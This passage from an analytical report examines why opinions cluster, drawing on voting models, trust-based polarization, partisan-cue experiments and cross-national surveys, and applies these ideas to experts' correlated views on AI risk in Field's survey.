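Condorcet's own method works much better here. On each question, about 600 of the 1,000 thinkers will be right, so the majority is practically certain to be right on all nine, and fifty followers cannot overturn it. The thinkers don't have to be perfectly independent either. Pivato (2017) proves in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* that a suitable voting rule still gives the right answer in very large groups of correlated voters, provided that the average covariance between voters becomes small as the group grows.

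Both methods fail if the thinkers share a source of error. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) points out that voters receive common signals from elites, the media and their friends. Suppose a persuasive but mistaken article lowers everyone's competence on one of the nine questions to 0.4. The majority will then get that question wrong. The tallest peak will also move to the combination with this one error, which about ten people will hold, while fewer than seven will hold the true one. Independent thinkers cluster around what their shared evidence suggests, which is the truth only if that evidence is good on every question.

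### How confident a member should be

Hyrum and Verlan Lewis think neither side is likely to have a monopoly on truth if no essence unites its positions. Hedden answers that they confuse individuals with clusters. A randomly chosen person is right on all ten questions only 0.6% of the time. But someone who holds exactly the most common combination of answers in one of two clusters is right on all ten about half the time, because one of those two combinations is entirely correct.

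The direction of this change is secure. Nearly everyone who is right about everything belongs to a core, so

P(all true | in a core) ≈ P(all true) / P(in a core),

and dividing by a number below 1 can only increase the result. The size of the change is another matter. For the probability to rise from 0.6% to one half, the two cores together can contain only about 1.2% of the population. Hedden's figure treats a member as equally likely to be in either core, but a larger core has more members. In the AI example, with about ten people at the truth and just over fifty at the leader's combination, a core member's chance of being right about everything is about one in six.

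On single questions, Hedden concedes much of the opposing argument. He says that if people can't tell which cluster surrounds the truth, their confidence in an answer should roughly equal the share of clusters that give it. With two clusters, that means confidence close to 1 where they agree and about 0.5 where they differ. People can break the tie with direct evidence on the questions, but not by pointing to the cluster they belong to.

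Learning about the clusters can make people less sure of each disputed answer but more sure of all of them together. Suppose two clusters agree on five of the AI questions and differ on four. Before learning about the clusters, a member was 60% confident of each answer and 1% confident of all nine. Afterwards, the member is nearly certain of the five agreed answers and 50% confident of each disputed one. Confidence in the whole set is now also 50%, because the four disputed answers are either all right or all wrong. If the disputed answers were independent, confidence in the whole set would be about 6%.

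On disputed questions, then, the advice comes close to the moderation that Joshi recommended. *Zetetic intransigence and democratic participation* (Joshi 2025) defends moderation without assuming that anyone is worse than chance. Suppose that you are right 90% of the time and an opponent is right 60% of the time. When you disagree, either you are right and the opponent is wrong (0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36) or the reverse (0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06), so your confidence should fall from 90% to 0.36/0.42, or 86%. One weaker opponent makes little difference. Many would make a large one, but only if they reached their views independently, so fifty followers of one leader count as a single opponent.

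Heninger suspected that two groups in AI disagree on every question, a pattern that raises a further difficulty. In the model, a follower cluster should disagree with the truth on only about 40% of the questions, or three or four out of nine. The probability that a leader is wrong on all nine is 0.4⁹, or about 1 in 3,800. Two leaders differ on any one question with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, and on all nine with probability 0.48⁹, or about 1 in 740. Exact opposition is therefore about five times as likely between two groups of followers as between followers and the truth. Hedden's model thus only partly answers Huemer's question of why a true cluster should have an opposite at all.

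His observation that people overlook the questions everyone agrees on is a partial answer. A list of only the disputes between two clusters will make them look like complete opposites. This explanation is plausible for party politics, but less clearly applies to Heninger's list, which covers what seemed relevant to AI doom, whether or not two camps disputed it.

### A peak without a correlation

Clusters and correlations usually come up together in this debate, but independent thinkers of equal competence produce a cluster and no correlation. Hedden does not make this point, which is this report's own analysis. It is easiest to see with 1,000 thinkers and two questions:

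| | Right on the second | Wrong on the second |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the first | 360 | 240 |
| Wrong on the first | 240 | 160 |

The most common combination of answers is the true one. But 60% of the 600 people who are right on the first question are also right on the second, and so are 60% of the 400 who are wrong on the first. Knowing one answer therefore doesn't help you guess the other, and r is exactly 0. The same holds for every pair of questions in a longer list.

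All the correlation in the simplest version of the model therefore comes from the followers. A follower's answer to one question is a clue to which leader that person follows, and so to their other answers. The correlation arises because people follow different leaders, or because some follow nobody. If everyone deferred to the same leader with the same probability, deciding separately on each question whether to defer, the correlation between answers would again be zero. Shared premises could also produce a correlation, but the model excludes them by making the questions independent.

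A strong correlation requires many followers. Adding fifty people, divided between two opposite leaders, to the 1,000 thinkers produces a correlation of only about 0.05. To reach 0.37, the typical strength implied by Cullen's survey of political opinions, a little over a third of the population would have to follow one of the two leaders. In that population, someone in a core would be right on all nine questions about 2% of the time, against 1% for a person picked at random. Being in a cluster is still good news, as Hedden says, but only slightly. If independent thinkers had a competence of 0.9, there could be both a strong correlation and a high chance of being right, but then about 85% of the population would agree on each question, and the questions would hardly be controversial.

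Unequal competence changes this only a little. *Proxy Voting for Better Outcomes* (2016) contains a model in which each person has their own error rate, which applies to every issue. If half of the 1,000 thinkers have a competence of 0.5 and half have 0.7, the number who hold the all-true set rises from about ten to 21, but the correlation between answers is only 0.04.

A survey of AI opinion that reports only correlations therefore cannot reveal a truth cluster. Heninger found three uncorrelated pairs among machine learning researchers, but independent thinkers would produce that result whether or not a small group of them had everything right. To reveal such a group, a survey would have to report how many people hold each complete set of answers.

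### Cones and cylinders

With such a count, the shape of a cluster might help to show whether it formed around the truth or around a leader. Hedden pictures the combinations laid out on a plane, with similar ones close together and the height above each equal to the number of people who hold it. The truth cluster is a cone. In the AI example, ten people hold the combination at the peak, about seven hold each neighbouring one, and between four and five hold each of the next ones out. A follower cluster is a cylinder because followers copy all of the leader's beliefs. More than fifty people hold the leader's exact combination, and only one to three hold each neighbouring one.

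He calls this difference an artefact of the model, because it depends on followers copying their leader on every question. If fifty followers each defer to their leader on each question with a probability of 90% and otherwise judge for themselves, about 32 of them end up on the leader's exact combination and one or two on each neighbour, which makes the cluster a steep cone. Truth clusters can be equally steep. If the thinkers have competence p, the height of a neighbour relative to the peak is (1 − p)/p, which is two thirds for a competence of 0.6 but only one nineteenth for 0.95. An observer who doesn't know how able the thinkers are therefore can't tell whether a steep cone consists of loyal followers or very able thinkers.

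Computer scientists have met the same problem when combining answers from many workers or websites. *Frustratingly Easy Truth Discovery* (2019) gives more weight to workers whose answers resemble other people's, on the "Anna Karenina principle" that competent workers are alike while incompetent ones go wrong in their own ways. An acknowledged weakness is that a group can raise its own weight by submitting similar answers. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) instead treats shared mistakes as evidence of copying, because two independent sources will seldom make the same one. Identifying mistakes seems to require already knowing the truth, so the paper proposes repeatedly estimating the truth, the accuracy of the sources and the copying between them in turn.

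Shared mistakes are weaker evidence against independence on yes-or-no questions, because there is only one way to be wrong. Two independent thinkers who are each right 60% of the time will make the same mistake on 16% of such questions. Most forecasts about AI also can't be checked yet, so we can't tell which shared answers are mistakes.

The philosopher Daniel Greco suggested to Hedden a clue that doesn't depend on the shape of the clusters. The American parties have changed their positions over time, which gives some reason to doubt that either is the group clustered around the truth. This clue is harder to use for AI, because each new generation of systems changes the evidence, and a careful forecaster's answers should change with it.

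## How unrelated opinions become joined, and the traces this leaves

If the shape of a cluster can't distinguish followers from able thinkers, an observer can ask how its members formed their opinions. People may distrust anyone who disagrees with them about something else, copy whoever took a position first, let the same mood influence every answer, or reason from a shared premise. Any of these can make answers to different questions correlate, but they differ in whether the correlation has anything to do with the truth and in what other traces an observer should expect to find.

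### Distrust that spreads between topics

A person can have a good reason to join two opinions even though neither is evidence for the other. Dellsén, in *Interthematic Polarization*, argues that disagreement about one subject is often a reason to trust someone less about another. Suppose you believe a claim P. Alex agrees with you and Dana does not. The two of them then tell you opposite things about an unrelated claim, Q. Dellsén thinks you could reason roughly like this:

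1. My belief about P is true, so Dana's is false.
2. Dana's mistake must come from faulty reasoning, misleading evidence or both.
3. Faulty reasoning about P is some reason to expect faulty reasoning about Q, and misleading evidence about P is some reason to expect misleading evidence about Q.
4. I therefore have some reason to suspect what Dana thinks about Q.
5. Other things being equal, I should put less confidence in Dana's word about Q.

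Nothing similar counts against Alex, so your view of Q moves towards Alex's. When many people reason this way, their answers about P and Q become correlated.

One might object that you have no right to call Dana wrong. On the Equal Weight View, a position in the philosophy of disagreement, people who are equally able and equally well informed should end up with the same confidence once they learn that they disagree. Dellsén replies that exact equals are rare and that most people barely change their confidence when others disagree with them. If Dana refuses to adjust, you have a new reason to doubt that Dana is your equal.

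How far distrust should spread depends on the subjects. Someone who mistakes correlation for causation in one debate will probably do it in others, but a person who struggles with hard mathematics may be an excellent judge of other people's motives. Similarly, a person with misleading evidence about climate change may well have misleading evidence about the measles vaccine, because the same outlets cover both, but their evidence about their own bank balance comes from elsewhere. Dellsén adds that even separate sources aren't fully independent, since someone who chose one bad source is more likely to have chosen another. Dana may simply have had a bad day when thinking about P, but unless you are certain of that, you still have some reason for distrust.

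Dellsén does not say how strong "some reason" is, and it can be very weak. In an invented case, half of all informants are right 80% of the time on every subject and the other half guess. You are 70% sure of P and have no view on Q. Alex agrees with you about P and Dana does not. When they contradict each other about Q, Bayes' rule gives Alex a 54% chance of being right. That chance would be 61% if you were certain of P, and 50% if you were 50% sure. It would reach 77% only after Alex had agreed with you and Dana had disagreed on five questions, all of which you were certain about. So a single disagreement justifies trusting Alex slightly more, and strong correlations require a long history of disagreement or people who are surer of themselves than they should be. At worst, Dana's opinion about Q is no evidence either way, and it never becomes evidence for the opposite view.

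Whether this process leads towards the truth depends on where a person starts. The same reasoning teaches someone who is right about P to listen to better informants and someone who is wrong to listen to worse ones. Dellsén concludes that this kind of polarization is often a failure of social arrangements, such as a society's media, rather than of individual rationality.

Dellsén also uses the argument against Joshi, who found it hard to see how a large group could be consistently wrong about unrelated questions. A group could be wrong in this way without any special psychological defect if its members get their news from the same unreliable sources. But a partisan who explains the other side's beliefs this way still needs evidence that the other side's sources are worse, and the other side will say the same about the partisan's sources.

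### A simulated community

Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, simulated a community whose members trust those who already agree with them. Each agent faces two unrelated problems. Each problem is a choice between a familiar action that succeeds half the time and a newer one that succeeds slightly more often, like a doctor's choice between two pills. Agents start with random degrees of confidence that the newer action is better. In every round, they take whichever action they think is better a fixed number of times, then share the results with everyone. If they all trusted each other's results completely, they would always reach a consensus, though occasionally a false one.

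Mistrust enters through a formula. When an agent hears a reported result E, its confidence that E really happened is

1 − d · m · (1 − P(E)),

or zero if that comes out negative. P(E) is how probable the agent found the result beforehand, m is the strength of mistrust in the community, and d is the distance between the two agents' opinions. The distance covers both problems at once:

d = √((difference on the first)² + (difference on the second)²).

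Two agents who agree perfectly about the second problem but hold opposite views on the first are therefore 1 apart. A report makes the listener find E more probable only if d < 1/m. With m = 2, agents more than half a unit apart don't learn from each other, even about a problem on which they agree. In one version of the model they ignore each other's reports, and in another they count them as evidence against E.

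Weatherall and O'Connor ran each combination of settings 1,024 times. In the simplest runs, half the agents were certain from the start that the newer action was better on the first problem, and half were certain that it was not. When agents also split on the second problem, their opinions on the two problems were more strongly correlated than in comparison runs where agents judged trust separately for each problem. The same happened when both opinions started out random and developed together. The correlation was strongest at moderate levels of mistrust. When mistrust was very high, agents split into four camps, one for each combination of answers, and the correlation fell even though the community was at its most divided.

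The answers that ended up together varied from run to run, because nothing about the problems connected them. The effect on accuracy was more consistent, with agents holding fewer true beliefs as mistrust rose above a low level. An agent who wrongly prefers the familiar action stops trying the newer one, so useful evidence about the newer action comes only from people that agent no longer listens to.

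Weatherall and O'Connor present their model only as a demonstration that distrust *could* produce factions without any ideology. Their agents are all honest and their results unbiased, so distrust can do little except harm. In a community with propagandists, it might protect people. The outcome also depends on how the agents measure the distance between their beliefs. If they judged each other by their closest point of agreement, every additional topic would be a new chance to find common ground. Dellsén objects that the simulated agents discount evidence about a question because they disagree about that very question. That is harder to defend than discounting a person's word on one question because of a disagreement about another.

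An older model by the political scientist Robert Axelrod suggests why there might be only a few camps. It simulates villages that copy traits from their neighbours, more often when they already have much in common. Dellsén reports that some of Axelrod's simulations with 10,000 villages ended with only about two groups on average, far fewer than in middle-sized communities. Copying in this model does not depend on evidence, so the existence of two large camps is not evidence that a question has two well-supported answers.

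### Following whoever spoke first

People can also acquire a package of opinions more directly, by adopting those of their own side. Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, tested how much such packages depend on chance. They recruited equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and randomly assigned them to ten "worlds". Everyone gave opinions on up to 20 unfamiliar issues that might one day become controversial, such as whether to ban cryptocurrencies. In two worlds, people answered without knowing what anyone else thought. In the other eight, they saw which party had been more likely to agree so far in their world, and their answers updated what the next person saw.

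In the first of two experiments, with 2,271 participants, this information widened the gap between the parties. Among people who identified strongly with a party, the shares of Democrats and Republicans agreeing with a statement differed by an average of 10 percentage points in the independent worlds and 29 in the worlds with this information. Thirteen of the 20 issues appealed more to Democrats in one world and more to Republicans in another. In one world, Republicans favoured the great books, obedience and petrol engines, while Democrats favoured robot lawyers, licensed jurors and group loyalty. One could easily invent a philosophy to explain either list.

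The first ten people to answer had a large effect. Their partisan division on an issue correlated at 0.67 with the division among everyone who came later. The division in the independent worlds predicted the outcome much less well. Macy and colleagues give that correlation as 0.18 in one passage and 0.43 in another.

Correlations between issues were just as accidental. Of the 190 possible pairs among the 20 issues, 129 correlated clearly in at least one of the eight worlds, but the correlations in one world explained on average only 3% of the variation in the correlations in another. In two worlds, people who supported banning cryptocurrencies were less likely to agree that life will be better in a hundred years (r = −0.23 and −0.18), while in a third they were more likely to agree (r = 0.20).

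Macy and colleagues did a good deal to encourage conformity. They chose issues on which few people had settled views, printed them in party colours, and asked for each person's opinion "as a Democrat" or "as a Republican". The experiment therefore shows what copying can do on new questions, but not that copying produced the divisions over abortion or guns. But questions about advanced AI were new quite recently, and early positions on them may have had a lot of influence. In remarks reported by SciTechDaily, one of the researchers suggested that partisan positions "may just be identity markers, like bumper stickers". An identity marker is a belief that someone holds or voices largely because it shows which group they belong to.

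People can follow a cue and still think. In *Party Over Policy* (2003), a set of four experiments, Cohen gave strongly partisan American students a newspaper report about a welfare plan. For some students, the plan was more generous than any real American programme and paid a family with one child almost $800 a month, while for others it was harsher than any real programme and paid $250. The report said that 95% of either House Democrats or House Republicans supported the plan. On a scale from 1 to 7, liberals gave an average of 5.46 to plans that Democrats backed and 3.15 to plans that Republicans backed. Conservatives gave 5.49 to Republican plans and 2.69 to Democratic ones. Whether the plan was generous or harsh had no direct effect on either group's ratings.

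These students remembered the details of the plans accurately. In a later experiment, those who saw party labels said they had read as closely as those who didn't, and they recalled as much. But the label changed how they understood the policy. Liberals who learned that Democrats opposed a job-training scheme thought more about menial work, while those who weren't told this thought more about good wages. The students also believed the details of the policy had swayed them far more than their party had.

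The samples were small (29 to 79 students per experiment), but other research has found similar effects. Nemčok, Wass and Vesa, in *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State*, used two reforms in Finland as a natural experiment and found that voters' preferences shifted in response to welfare measures their own parties had initiated. In a study described in the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), people relied less on party cues when they had clear information about a policy, but encouraging them to think harder made no measurable difference.

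People who copy their opinions are as reliable as the people they copy, as in Hedden's model. But copying doesn't correct early mistakes, and a coincidence among the first ten people can link two unrelated opinions for everyone after them.

### Moods and first impressions

A single feeling can also influence many judgements. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike examined army officers' ratings of their subordinates and found that scores for physique, intelligence, leadership and character were more closely correlated than the qualities themselves plausibly could be. Officers who thought well of a man overall rated him higher on every quality, which Thorndike called the halo effect.

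In 2011 the economist Tyler Cowen named a similar pattern in opinions about the world the "fallacy of mood affiliation". People first choose a mood, such as optimism about technology, and then collect views that suit it. Heninger's general factor of doom is mood affiliation with pessimism.

In 2000 Melissa Finucane, Paul Slovic and colleagues gave people information about either the risks or the benefits of technologies such as nuclear power. People told only that the benefits were large tended to judge the risks smaller, and those told only that the risks were small tended to judge the benefits larger. The information had made them like the technology more, and they seem to have based both judgments on how much they liked it.

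A disposition can lead someone to true beliefs even if it doesn't depend on the facts. Joshi discusses research by John Hibbing and colleagues suggesting that conservatives have a stronger "negativity bias", meaning they pay more attention to threats. He points out that how much negativity is useful depends on how dangerous the world is. A gloomy person will make the same forecasts whether the world is dangerous or safe, and many of them will be correct if it is dangerous. Those correct forecasts are evidence about the world only if something besides the person's gloom produced them.

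### One premise behind several opinions

The remaining process produces a legitimate correlation, because one belief gives its holder reasons for several others. Someone who thinks governments usually carry out their plans badly has some reason to doubt both a public housing scheme and a new industrial policy. Someone who rejects that view lacks this reason, so the two will tend to disagree about both policies, even if each thinks independently.

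Opinions derived from a shared premise are as reliable as the premise and the steps from it. A false premise produces a coherent set of mistakes, and people can copy a premise from others and still reason from it without error. Finding the premise shows that the opinions are connected by reasoning, but not that they are true.

The premise must also be more than a name for the package. Weatherall and O'Connor observe that one can always define an ideology as believing whatever the members of a group believe. Such a definition fits every group and explains nothing about it. Sowell's and Lakoff's theories at least avoid this problem, because a person can have a view of human nature or family life without having heard of either political party.

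### Five tests

Each process should leave its own traces, which suggests five questions to ask about any pair of correlated beliefs. The table gives the answers to expect when only one process is operating, though usually several will be.

| | Distrust across topics | Copying early movers | Mood | Shared premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can holders state the inference? | They can say whom they trust and why | They can often supply one afterwards | Seldom | Yes |
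| Does the correlation have the sign that logic predicts? | Only by chance | Only by chance | Gloomy answers go together, whatever logic predicts | Yes |
| Does it recur in other communities? | Only if trust began along the same lines | Only if the same people moved first | Yes, where people's moods vary | Yes, where people differ over the premise |
| When evidence moves one belief, does the other move? | Only if the evidence changes whom they trust | Only if the leaders move | Yes, even if the evidence has no bearing on it | Yes, if the evidence bears on the premise |
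| Does it vanish once the premise is held fixed? | No | No | No | Yes |

Asking people for the inference behind their opinions is the easiest test to run, but also the easiest to pass without having reasoned that way. Cohen's students gave their philosophy of government as a main reason for their opinions. They did hold such a philosophy, since liberals who read about the welfare plans without party labels preferred the generous plan to the harsh one, by 4.75 to 3.31. But when Democrats backed the harsh plan and Republicans the generous one, liberals preferred the harsh plan, by 5.00 to 3.20, and still said that their philosophy mattered much more than the parties. A stricter test would give the premise to people who don't yet know which conclusion their side favours, and see what they infer.

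Asking people to explain an opinion can also change it. In the second experiment by Macy and colleagues, participants had to choose an explanation for their party's likely view of each issue, then predict which party would agree more, for a chance to win $100, before giving their own opinion. Social influence weakened. The partisan divisions in the independent worlds now correlated at 0.69 with those in the other worlds, while the first ten people's answers correlated at only 0.42. A survey that asks for explanations first may therefore find more reasoned opinions than people ordinarily have. Failing to give an explanation doesn't prove much either, since many people hold a sound belief because they heard it from someone who could explain it.

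Huemer raised the question about signs. In a passage reprinted in *The clustering of political beliefs* (2008), he argues that if animals have rights, it is much more likely that fetuses do. People who oppose abortion should therefore tend to support animal rights, but Huemer says they tend to oppose them. A correlation with the wrong sign is more suspicious than a surprising one with the right sign, because bad reasoning about a connection should weaken the correlation, not reverse it.

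But the predicted sign depends on what else people believe. One objection to Huemer's example, published on Econlib (2006), is that many opponents of abortion are religious and their religion teaches that animals exist for human use. The observed sign makes sense given that premise. A secular premise can also produce it, since someone who thinks that only the capacity to suffer confers rights may conclude that a pig has them and an early fetus does not. Huemer's prediction holds only among people for whom animals and fetuses raise the same question. The test works best when both sides of a dispute can agree on the sign before seeing the data, and it is of little use for pairs of beliefs where there are good arguments for either sign.

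### Whether the pattern travels

If two opinions go together because of the reasons for them, people elsewhere who have the same reasons should hold them together too. The largest test of this has been on economic and cultural opinions. *Are Cultural and Economic Conservatism Positively Correlated?* (Malka, Lelkes and Soto, 2017) used 229 national surveys from 99 countries, with 325,802 respondents between 1989 and 2014. It paired each of three cultural attitudes (on sexual morality, immigration and women's role in the workforce) with each of two economic ones (on social welfare and on private or government ownership of business), making six pairs.

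The average correlation across countries was slightly negative for every pair of opinions, between −0.01 and −0.06, whereas most correlations would be positive if right-wing opinions naturally went together. Depending on the pair, the correlation was significantly positive in 7% to 21% of countries and significantly negative in 34% to 58%. In 20 of the 25 formerly communist countries with data, opposition to immigration went with support for social welfare, and the relation was not significantly reversed in any of the 25. The familiar Western combination of right-wing opinions appeared mainly among people with a strong interest in politics in developed, culturally less traditional countries, and even there the correlation was weak.

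These averages are small partly because the questions were crude. The two items that made up the social welfare measure correlated at only 0.22, and measures that noisy will hide much of any real relation. But random noise can't turn a positive correlation negative, so the differences in sign between countries need another explanation.

Malka and colleagues suggest that two opposing influences are at work. People with a strong need for security and certainty tend to want both traditional norms and a state that protects them economically, which puts them on the right culturally and on the left economically. People with less education and income show the same combination. Political talk in many countries has the opposite effect, because it presents right-wing views on both subjects as a set. Malka and colleagues stress that their data can't establish causes, but the result is still strong evidence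 against the idea that the Western package follows from logic anyone would recognise.

Their explanation also shows how the test can mislead. A temperament that exists everywhere can join the same two opinions everywhere, with no inference between them. Conversely, a real connection could look like a local custom if only careful people notice it. Politically engaged people join their opinions more often than others do, perhaps because they hear more party messages, but perhaps because they have thought more about how the subjects relate.

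Communities must also be separate for the comparison to mean much. The parallel worlds in Macy and colleagues' study had no contact with each other, which is why their figure of 3% is so informative. Researchers in London and San Francisco who have read the same books about AI are closer to a single community than to two separate ones.

### Moving one belief, or holding one still

The fourth test follows people over time, checking whether their opinion on B changes after they see evidence about A that has no bearing on B. If the beliefs are logically independent, it shouldn't, but in the experiment by Finucane and colleagues it did. If opinions on both A and B follow from a premise, evidence against that premise should weaken both. If the opinions are badges, they may survive the loss of the premise and change at once when a leader's position does. Macy and colleagues recall a case, described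 by the political scientist John Zaller, in which Republicans sharply changed their minds about wage and price controls when President Nixon, a Republican, introduced them in 1971. The economics of price controls could not have changed as quickly as the party's position did.

Outside a laboratory, evidence rarely bears on only one belief. A serious accident with an AI system might tell people something about both the technology and the regulators who failed to prevent it, so they could reasonably revise both opinions. Dellsén's argument implies a less obvious complication. Someone who discovers that they were wrong about P has reason to trust Dana more, and may then revise their view of Q on Dana's word. Evidence about P has then reasonably led them to change their view of Q, even though P and Q are unrelated. To detect this, an experimenter would have to check whether the person's trust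 in their informants had changed. A belief that doesn't change immediately may also change later, since people take time to work out all the consequences of a new fact.

The last test looks only at people who agree about the premise. If the premise is the sole link between A and B, knowing someone's view of A should then be no help in guessing their view of B. With survey data a researcher can approximate this by calculating a partial correlation, the correlation that remains between A and B after allowing for the premise C:

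r(AB, C fixed) = (r(AB) − r(AC) · r(BC)) / √((1 − r(AC)²)(1 − r(BC)²)).

Cullen's survey gives a rough example. If respondents' left–right label correlated at 0.53 (the middle of the reported range) with their views on both the minimum wage and policing, then holding the label fixed would roughly halve the correlation between those views, from 0.44 to 0.22.

The remaining correlation may mean that something besides a general outlook joins the two opinions, or only that the label measures that outlook badly. A poorly measured premise therefore makes legitimate correlations look suspicious.

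It is just as easy to overlook real copying. People who copy their party's opinions usually adopt its label too, so holding the label fixed removes some of the correlation that copying produced, as if the label were a reason for the opinions. The analysis should hold fixed a substantive claim, such as "governments usually carry out their plans badly", and never membership of a group.

Membership can distort the result even when the researcher doesn't include it in the formula, because many surveys only reach members. Suppose that 400 people divide equally among the four possible combinations of views on whether powerful AI will come soon and whether it will be hard to align, so the two views are uncorrelated. Everyone who expects powerful AI soon, thinks alignment will be hard, or both joins a field that works on AI safety, which gives it 300 members. All 100 members who don't expect powerful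 AI soon think alignment will be hard, since otherwise they wouldn't have joined, while only half of the other 200 do. Among members the correlation is −0.5. A survey of the field would suggest that one belief is a reason against the other, but including the 100 people who didn't join would bring the correlation back to zero.

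## What surveys of AI opinion show

Surveys of AI opinion usually report the average answer to each question, which doesn't show whether the same people gave all the pessimistic answers. Field also looked at how experts' answers correlated, to find out why they disagree so widely about AI catastrophe.

Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses (about 10%). Most invitations went to researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Others went to doctoral students, LinkedIn contacts and fellows of ERA:AI, a Cambridge research programme that also funded the survey. About 66% of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

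Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). To choose the statements, Field used a language model to extract the main objections to AI safety from 42 interviews with AI experts, then reworded the top nine. The table lists shortened versions of the statements, with the share of people who agreed and the average rating in each profession.

| Statement | Agree | Safety | Academic | Industry |
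|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far off to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that matters morally | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that misbehave | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
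| Advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

### Tools and agents

Field drew a network of the five statements with the strongest correlations, plus people's views on how soon anyone *should* build AGI. A line joined two items if their correlation (r) was at least 0.25 and statistically significant (p < 0.05). Field saw two worldviews in the pattern. People who regard AI as a "controllable tool" tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can switch them off and that the risks are overstated. People who regard it as an "uncontrollable agent" expect future systems to have drives for self-preservation and want researchers to be concerned about catastrophe.

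The correlations are probably not due to chance. Nine statements make 36 pairs, and with about a hundred respondents, chance alone would produce on average fewer than one correlation of 0.25 or more in either direction. But their size is uncertain, because a correlation of 0.25 among 111 people is compatible with a true value from about 0.07 to 0.42.

The division into two clusters is less secure, because the clusters are groups of statements rather than people. Worried experts will tend to reject the three "tool" statements and accept the two "agent" statements, and unworried experts to do the opposite, so the correlations between the two sets should be negative. Field's rule, read literally, draws lines only for positive correlations. It would therefore split the statements into two groups even if the experts did not form two camps.

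The linked statements are not independent in Hedden's sense either. An AI without goals has no drive to preserve itself, and one without that drive should be easier to switch off. These three statements form a single view of AI, and someone who holds it has a reason to think the risks are overstated. The preferred date for AGI is connected too, since people who think a technology is dangerous have reason to want it later. Ratings of the claim that we can always turn AIs off averaged 3.4 among respondents who wanted AGI soon and 1.8 among those who never wanted it. Field describes the correlation between preferred dates and views on the seriousness of the risk as one of the strongest in the data. That correlation doesn't show whether people who *expect* AGI soon are more worried.

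Beliefs about AI are also less tightly grouped than the "tool" and "agent" labels suggest. If 42% agreed that AGI is too far off to worry about and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, at least 19% must have agreed with both, even though the labels would put those answers on opposite sides. These respondents may have been thinking of catastrophes from less advanced systems.

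The statement about moral status barely correlated with the others. Field counts it as common ground, with similar support in every profession, though safety researchers on average rated it a full point higher than academics did.

### Knowing the vocabulary

Field also asked people how well they knew four concepts from AI safety. Only 21% said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. The figure was 23% for scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors.

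In Field's survey, people familiar with AI safety concepts tended to be more worried about AI risk. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated. Among people familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the literature than from rejecting its premises.

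Causation could equally run the other way, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about AI safety. The correlation is also modest, since familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in views on whether the risks are overstated.

In an experiment within the same survey, Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings, then asked for the ratings again. Three were warnings, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and by Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essay describes a dramatic near future. The fourth was a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither AGI nor human extinction. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but Field could not establish from the data that the readings had any effect.

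Field takes this resistance as evidence that experts have robust and coherent worldviews. But only 87 people got past the readings, or about 22 for each, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. People whose nine opinions were unrelated might also have ignored a five-minute text. The experiment also can't show whether changing one belief would change the others, because it didn't clearly change any.

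### What happens when professions are pooled

If two professions give different average answers to two questions, the answers will correlate in a survey that combines the professions, even if they are unrelated within each one. Field's averages can be used to estimate how much of a correlation arises this way, though the calculation is this report's own.

For each profession, take the distance between its average and the overall average on both statements, multiply the two distances, and weight the product by the profession's share of the sample. Then add up the results and divide by the standard deviations of the two statements, which measure how widely individual answers vary:

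r(groups) = Σ w(x̄ − X)(ȳ − Y) / (sₓ · s_y),

where w is a profession's share, x̄ and ȳ are its averages, and X and Y are the averages for everyone.

Safety researchers were 1.58 points below the average on "risks are overstated" and 1.44 below on "we can always turn off AIs". The product of these differences is 2.27, and safety researchers make up about a tenth of the three professions, so they contribute 0.23 to the covariance. Academics and industry workers together add 0.02. The standard deviations are 1.19 and 1.32, so the correlation is 0.25 / (1.19 × 1.32), or about 0.16.

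| Paired with "catastrophic risks are overstated" | r from professional differences alone |
|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs | 0.16 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | −0.14 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that matters morally | −0.12 |
| Advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives | −0.05 |

A correlation of 0.16 is well over half the threshold for linking a pair in Field's network. It could arise even if views of the off switch and views of the risks were unrelated within every profession.

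This part of the correlation also depends on very few people. All nine averages for safety researchers are multiples of 1/7 (1.57 is 11/7 and 1.29 is 9/7, for example), which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the ERA:AI fellowship. If seven people with similar training did produce most of the 0.16, it is weak evidence about safety researchers in general.

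A correlation that arises from differences between professions can be real. Safety researchers do hold both opinions, perhaps because those opinions led them into the field. But such a correlation doesn't show that experts in every profession tend to hold the two opinions together.

Estimates of AI risk can differ as much between employers as between professions. In a 2021 survey, 44 people working on long-term AI risk estimated the chance that the future would be drastically worse because AI systems did not do what their deployers wanted. The average estimate was 80% among staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI, and about 21% among OpenAI staff. In a combined sample, any other belief on which these two groups differ will correlate with the risk estimates.

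Pooling can hide correlations too, as when positive and negative ones cancelled out in Malka and colleagues' averages across countries.

### People who have already decided to worry

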